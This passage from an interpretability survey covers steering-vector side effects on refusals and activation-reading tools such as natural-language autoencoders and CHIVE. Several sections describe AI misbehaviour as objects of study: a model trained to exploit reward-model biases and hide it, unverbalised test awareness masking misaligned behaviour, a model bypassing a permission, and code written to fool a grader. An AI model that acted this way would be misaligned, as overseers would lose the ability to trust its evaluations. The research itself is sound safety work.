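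On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.80 for stronger models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast scored 0.48 to 0.65. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which tries to forecast the same kind of change from a dataset's average activations, also reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators can spot the warning signs by reading the data.

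A forecaster with a score of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. At its chosen threshold, it was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, but only about 22 per cent of the real cases were failures. If it is equally accurate on both, it would flag 39 of every 100 real cases, of which 15 would be failures, and miss about 7 other failures. The forecaster was also less clearly useful outside multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used its forecasts to filter training data for GPT-4.1, an audit based on long conversations found no clear difference between the resulting model and one trained without filtering.

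### Preventative steering

Preventative steering also uses persona vectors, but during training. It adds an unwanted trait's vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights to produce it.

Suppose a model's activations contain 2 units of a trait and fitting the training examples requires 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the other 3. If the developer adds those 3 units with a steering vector during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the trait stays at 2 after the vector is removed. If the developer adds 4, training changes the weights to supply 1 unit less, and the trait ends at 1. Real training is less exact, but this would explain why preventative steering can take a trait below its original level.

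Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6 to 93 per cent, but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector while the finished model ran returned hallucination to its original level, but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent. Preventative steering reduced hallucination to the same level while leaving accuracy at 79 per cent and preserving scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test. On harmless medical data, preventative steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination to about zero with hardly any effect on MMLU. Chen and Arditi did not measure refusals in any of these experiments.

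### An audit of preventative steering

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues measured how this steering affects safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. General ability did not noticeably decline. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any sweep, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

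Harmful compliance changed enormously when they steered against hallucination:

| Model | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

These rates come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and fell by 39 to 85 points. The intervention did far more to refusals than to hallucination, its actual target. Most of the fall came at strengths of 1.25 or less, while hallucination scores were still above 96 per cent. (Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi had steered them all, which may be why the trait proved so stubborn.)

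Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on HarmBench but fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another benchmark. In Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 20 to 14 per cent on HarmBench and rose slightly on XSTest. In Qwen2.5 14B, it began and ended at 48 per cent on HarmBench and fell from 67 to 61 per cent on a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, but rose from 42 to 59 per cent on XSTest. A developer who had tested only HarmBench would have missed that 17-point rise, though Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy shifts as modest. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

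The fall in harmful compliance is welcome, but it was not predicted. Nobody designed the hallucination vector to change refusals, and the checks developers normally run, for the trait, coherence and ability, did not show that it would. Without knowing why refusals increased, a developer can't expect the same effect in another model or dataset. In Llama, the benefit shrank at the highest strengths, where harmful compliance rose from a low of 14.5 per cent to 22.0 per cent.

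Some of the fall probably came from repairing earlier damage. Before any steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with 61 to 91 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 8 to 48 per cent for those trained on the sycophancy data. The vector may have kept fine-tuning from weakening refusals in the first place. The audit has no harmful compliance figures for the original models, so it can't show whether steering made them safer than they were before fine-tuning.

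It also cannot show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests. XSTest was designed to detect this problem, but Tang and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts. A model that refuses nearly everything would also have a very low harmful compliance rate, remain coherent and keep its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

### Cosine with the refusal direction

If a steering vector changes refusals because it overlaps with the refusal direction, researchers could use the dot product of the two to spot the risk before running any test. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tried this on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards behaviours such as openness, self-awareness and coordinating with other AIs, then measured how harmful compliance changed with steering strength.

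In five of the models, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance was −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors that pointed towards refusal made the model comply less, and those that pointed away made it comply more. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, where the correlation was 0.15. These figures come from one simple jailbreak template, chosen because it showed the clearest effect. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, so a correlation of −0.93 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.99.

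The same cosine also corresponds to different effect sizes in different models. An increase of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with a reduction in harmful compliance of about 4 percentage points per unit of strength in Llama 2 7B, and about 18 points in Qwen2.5 14B. A developer could use the cosine to rank vectors within one model, but not to predict the size of an effect in a new one.

Ong and colleagues found a very different result. Across 46 to 51 vectors per model, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and the change in refusals ranged from −0.11 to −0.22. The correlation would need to be clearly positive for the cosine to be a useful warning. The choice of models can't explain the difference between the studies, since both included Qwen2.5 7B. For that model, Ong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 with refusal, while the other study found −0.92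 with compliance.

The difference in test prompts is a more likely reason. Li and colleagues used harmful requests inside a jailbreak, where a small change can decide whether the model refuses. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which was borderline harmful, so the model had no reason to refuse most of them. They also limited each vector to strengths that left the text coherent. The cosine may therefore predict what happens to a model under attack but be a poor predictor of what happens in ordinary use. Running both sets of vectors on both sets of prompts would show whether the prompts explain the difference in results.

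Li and colleagues did find an effect on harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased false refusals, and a vector pointing the opposite way reduced them. This is another reason to add the missing half of XSTest to the audit of preventative steering.

### Removing the overlap

When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from steering vectors before using them, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. It should have disappeared if the overlap caused the whole effect. So the cosine can be an excellent predictor of the effect even though the component it measures accounts for a minority of it.

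Later layers could be responsible. The earlier vector v has a cosine of 0.3 to the refusal direction w and a strength of 5, so it directly adds 1.5 units of w. If a later layer adds one unit of w for every unit of v it receives, it adds another 5, and the total change along w is 6.5. Subtracting the overlap removes the 1.5 and reduces the amount of v to 5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 4.55, so the later layer still adds 4.55 units of w. The correction therefore removes 30 per cent of the total change along w. Refusal may also depend on several directions, in which case subtracting the overlap with one leaves the effect of the others.

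Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published in August, learned the direction to subtract instead of deriving it from harmful and harmless prompts. Their method looks for a direction whose removal from the steering vector restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting any loss of the intended effect and any rise in false refusals. They tested it on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over those three behaviours and seven test conditions, three of which used kinds of attack that were not in the training data:

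| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction undid 13 to 45 per cent of the added harmful compliance. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and reduced harmful compliance in both Qwen models to below its starting level. In the worst condition for Llama, harmful compliance was 51.2 per cent with the original vector, 51.4 per cent after removing the refusal direction, and 8.3 per cent after removing the learned direction.

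The corrected vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, with averages ranging from 88 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B to 113 per cent in Llama. False refusals on ordinary instructions did not noticeably increase. On XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is separable from the part that produces the intended effect. One of their own checks suggests that the separation is less clean. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, they repeated the training without the limits on false refusals and loss of the intended effect. Judged by harmful compliance alone, the result would have been the best version they made, at slightly below the unsteered model's level, but false refusals rose by 50.4 points and the intended effect reversed.

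The learned direction can be used to correct a side effect but not to predict it, because finding the direction requires running the steered model on harmful, harmless and behaviour-related prompts. A developer could measure the side effect directly from those runs. The learned direction does show that the ordinary refusal direction is often the wrong one to check. In Llama, steering either towards or away from the target behaviours could raise harmful compliance. A single cosine can't predict an increase in both cases, because reversing the steering vector flips the cosine's sign.

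### Choosing what to test

Before fine-tuning, a developer can use the projection difference to compare how datasets are likely to affect a known trait, provided the datasets resemble the situations the model will face. A forecaster that reads the data covers more failure modes and doesn't need access to activations. Either method can help the developer decide which dataset to inspect first, but neither is accurate enough to approve a dataset.

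The most useful guide to which behaviours a steering vector will change is a record of what earlier vectors changed in the same model. A strongly negative cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction is a reason to test refusals first, but refusals are worth testing even when the cosine is near zero, because most of the effect can come through later layers.

Developers therefore need to test refusals directly at the strength they plan to use, on more than one set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The same test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses too much will look safe. This also applies to activation capping, whose published checks covered ability but not false refusals. For preventative steering, the developer also has to compare the original model, one fine-tuned without the vector, and one fine-tuned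 with it. Without the original, the developer can't tell whether the steered model is safer than before fine-tuning or whether steering only prevented part of the harm fine-tuning caused.

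## What tools that read activations add to prediction

Each predictor in earlier sections reduces part of a model's internals to a number, such as a cosine or an overlap score, and forecasts one kind of effect. Other tools turn activations into words. If those words show what a model represents as it writes an answer, they might help developers forecast behaviours for which nobody has built a predictor.

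### Three ways to read an activation

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to read activations as well as to steer models. At each token, they see labels, usually written by a language model, for the strongest features. The set of features is fixed after training, so the readout cannot include a concept that has no feature.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles on activations from conversations, using questions whose answers could be found in the conversations' text. In one example, the user had asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle received an activation without the conversation and was trained to answer a question about how the assistant was engaging the user.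 A developer can then ask the trained oracle about something the text does not reveal, such as whether the model represents the conversation as a test.

Those oracles were unreliable. Rewording a question shifted their scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. They also produced false explanations, and they could guess from the wording of the question. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

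A natural-language autoencoder works without questions or a fixed list of features. It consists of two modules that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises

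error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained,

1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that half the activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the squared error is 0.08 and the share explained is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

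This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. The two modules could do equally well with a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstructions, so a private code is unlikely.

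False claims are a more serious problem. The descriptions often mention details that are not in the text, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims are more often true when they concern the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recur at neighbouring tokens. A reader can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about what the model was planning this way.

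### What the readings found in audits

Natural-language autoencoders have already helped researchers at Anthropic find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote a word of it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

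Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test there. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in ordinary use of the Claude website.

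These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses with 50 sampled tokens (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. Comparisons between settings are more informative than any single percentage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to make them. It fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic.

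The strongest evidence comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models favour chocolate. Auditing agents had to find the motive behind such habits. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural-language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for agents with other tools. An autoencoder trained at a later layer did not reveal the motive.

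A reader might have guessed some of the causes in these audits without any tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) told two older Claude models about four behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the switch into Russian. They left out the cause of each behaviour and asked for five guesses. Each model named the cause of each behaviour among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. If plausible guesses are that easy to produce, a tool that reads activations would be most useful for deciding which guess is right.

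### The CHIVE experiment

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a procedure called CHIVE (counterfactual hypothesis investigation via edits). It finds odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and measures what changes them:

1. The model under study wrote 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looked through the responses for unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30 per cent of the time, and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one.
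3. An Opus agent tested possible causes with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model wrote 30 new responses after each edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same yes-or-no question about every response.
4. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

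The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims that fell in between. The wide gap matters because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs half the time, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50. The false claims were plausible, since each came from an edit that the agent had thought worth testing.

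Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague causes, results that did not repeat, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B. Most of the behaviours were simple ones, such as coding mistakes and strange choices in stories, rather than safety behaviours.

A predictor agent received the conversation, the behaviour, its original frequency and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make five calls to one tool. Each call to a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder covered up to 32 tokens. Each call to an activation oracle asked it one question about the activations from a chosen stretch of text.

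The table shows the results for Gemma. Each score is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
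| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone with any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result for Qwen3 8B was the same. Allowing two or ten calls instead of five, or changing the number of tokens per call, did not help. Neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight. Across the settings tried with Opus, the difference from the transcript alone ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

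### Why the readings did not help

The predictors did take the readings into account. In the randomNum case, a description of Gemma's activations mentioned a random integer between min and max, which helped the predictor see that the names were misleading Gemma. In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its probability for the opposite claim, which was true, from 0.56 to 0.32.

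Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the readings include the cause and the behaviour but rarely the link between them. Natural-language autoencoders produced an explicit statement of the link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of it appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But nearly all the information in these hints was already in the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-only forecasts raised the score by only 0.001.

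When no link was stated, predictors with this tool tended to decide that an edit would have no effect. Their accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims. Given the number of claims of each kind, overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

This may also explain why the same kind of tool helped in the auditing game. Training had given that model a motive that appeared nowhere in the conversation, so any mention of reward models in the readings stood out. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behavior is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already see.

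Training on measured outcomes worked better than reading activations, up to a point. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on tens of thousands of these claims about themselves. On new claims, both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. However, a model trained on claims about another model forecast that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did, so there was no sign that the trained models drew on private knowledge of their own activations. (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data from Qwen3.6 27B.)

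The researchers note that some edits may have effects nobody could forecast without running them, so the best possible score is unknown. They also note that their filters favoured behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt. Forecasts of such behaviours have little practical value, because anyone can make the edit and see the result, and a whole investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude model fees. Developers most need tools that read activations where no such check exists. In a 21 August 2026 post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to read from activations. They still regard the failure on simple cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

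### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The missing link is an example of a general problem in reasoning about causes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as the running example.

A researcher who finds that certain activations in a layer are associated with refusals could use that layer to detect refusals. The association alone does not show that changing those activations would change refusals, because something earlier in the network might produce both.

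In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and measures whether refusals become more or less frequent. If they do, the changes affect refusal on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also affect it, and the effect may not survive a new jailbreak.

A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a model that complied with a particular request would have refused if a certain activation had been different. An average effect isn't enough to show whether such a claim is true, because steering can change the model's behavior on some prompts in the opposite direction from the average.

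An experimenter can run a model twice on the same prompt with the same random choices, once with steering and once without, and see both outcomes. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data therefore seems too pessimistic for cases like this one. It applies better to claims about what a model believed. For example, the August post discusses a safety report's finding that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. The finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. Testing this would require an edit that changes only the model's view of the bypass, and such an edit is often hard to design.

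Under this scheme, all three reading tools provide associations, sometimes weak ones, because automated feature labels can score well even on random structure. CHIVE asked the predictors about interventions, and an association does not guarantee a correct answer to such questions. Associations can still be useful evidence, since the predictors scored 0.81 with the transcript alone. Presumably they could combine the transcript with what they already knew about how language models respond to prompts, and the readings added nothing to that.

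### Edits to prompts and edits to internals

CHIVE tested only prompt edits, so it did not test whether tools that read activations help predict the effect of a steering vector, a weight edit or unlearning. The predictors also could not steer the model, since that might have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict.

Reading tools may add more to predictions about internal changes than to predictions about prompt edits. A predictor can read a prompt edit directly, whereas a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers that doesn't appear in a transcript from the unsteered model. A tool that described the vector in words would therefore give the predictor new information. A reading tool did help in the auditing game, where researchers had changed the model's weights, but the auditors were diagnosing a change that had already happened, which is easier than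 forecasting one.

The main reason to doubt that reading activations improves prediction is that a reading shows what an activation contains at one layer, while the effect of changing it depends on the later layers. For the same reason, causal tracing failed to predict which edits to facts would work, and some features detect a behaviour well but control it poorly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small experiment that goes from a reading to an internal change. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered the related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the two activations:

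h' = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though steering fully succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it consistently worked in Haiku 3.5, where researchers already knew which layer held the plan. The reading correctly indicated what to change, but researchers had to test the change to find out whether it would work and how strong it needed to be.

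Newer tools may come closer to predicting the effect of steering. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from the middle layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives how fast each number at a later point in a network changes as each number at an earlier point changes, so this lens, unlike the logit lens, should take some account of the later layers. Their preliminary results measure how reliably the lens detects intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. CHIVE did not include it, and reading concepts reliably would not by itself show that the lens can predict the effect of steering.

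A direct test could copy CHIVE's design. Researchers would apply a set of steering vectors at several strengths and measure refusals over 30 responses to each prompt. Predictors would then forecast the changes in refusals, some with a reading tool and some without. All of them should receive the examples used to make each vector and a record of earlier vectors' effects on the same model. Forecasts from such records have outperformed forecasts from a model's internals, so beating only a predictor that lacked this information would be weak evidence that a tool helps.

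### Disagreement over what interpretability is for

If a partial understanding of a model predicts so little, researchers could seek a complete one or settle for whatever works on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and chosen the practical course. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team also thought that advanced AI might arrive within a few years, and wanted its work to be useful by then.

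The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It later regretted this, because nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For instance, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did not generally perform better on unfamiliar data, although the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

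The team now recommends trying the simplest method first and using proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal. One of its examples is predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is close to what CHIVE tested eight months later. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, made from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team acknowledges that it is hard to tell in such cases whether steering revealed the behaviour or caused it.

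A similar difficulty is the main objection in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about probes that detect deception. It argues that using a tool without understanding the model only postpones the work of understanding until somebody has to validate the tool. A developer can check a jailbreak detector against the model's answers. But those answers may not show whether the model is inwardly deceiving someone, so validating a deception probe would take either a better understanding of the mechanism or better tests of behaviour.

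The objection is persuasive for hidden states such as deception, but much less so for most of the effects in this report. With enough test prompts and a good judge, researchers can check a forecast that steering will raise refusals by 20 points without having a theory of refusal.

Other critics worry about the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but says it does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post, argues that research judged by such tasks will continue only if it beats simple baselines, whether or not it teaches anyone how models work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a plan for their use. DeepMind's team accepts that this may be true and thinks part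 of the field should continue basic research, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team long aimed to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. The team also has to investigate real incidents, and often needs to find out what led the model to act as it did.

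Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The August post similarly advises treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence, and stating which findings a reader could have got from the transcript.

Monitoring requires less from activation readings than forecasting does. A monitor can work if certain readings accompany misbehaviour often enough, whatever the cause. But changing the model may weaken that association, so a developer who adds a steering vector would have to recheck any monitor that reads the altered activations. The evidence on this point covers only one concept, evaluation awareness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from it, at strengths that generally kept the model's text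 coherent, the readings moved in the expected direction.
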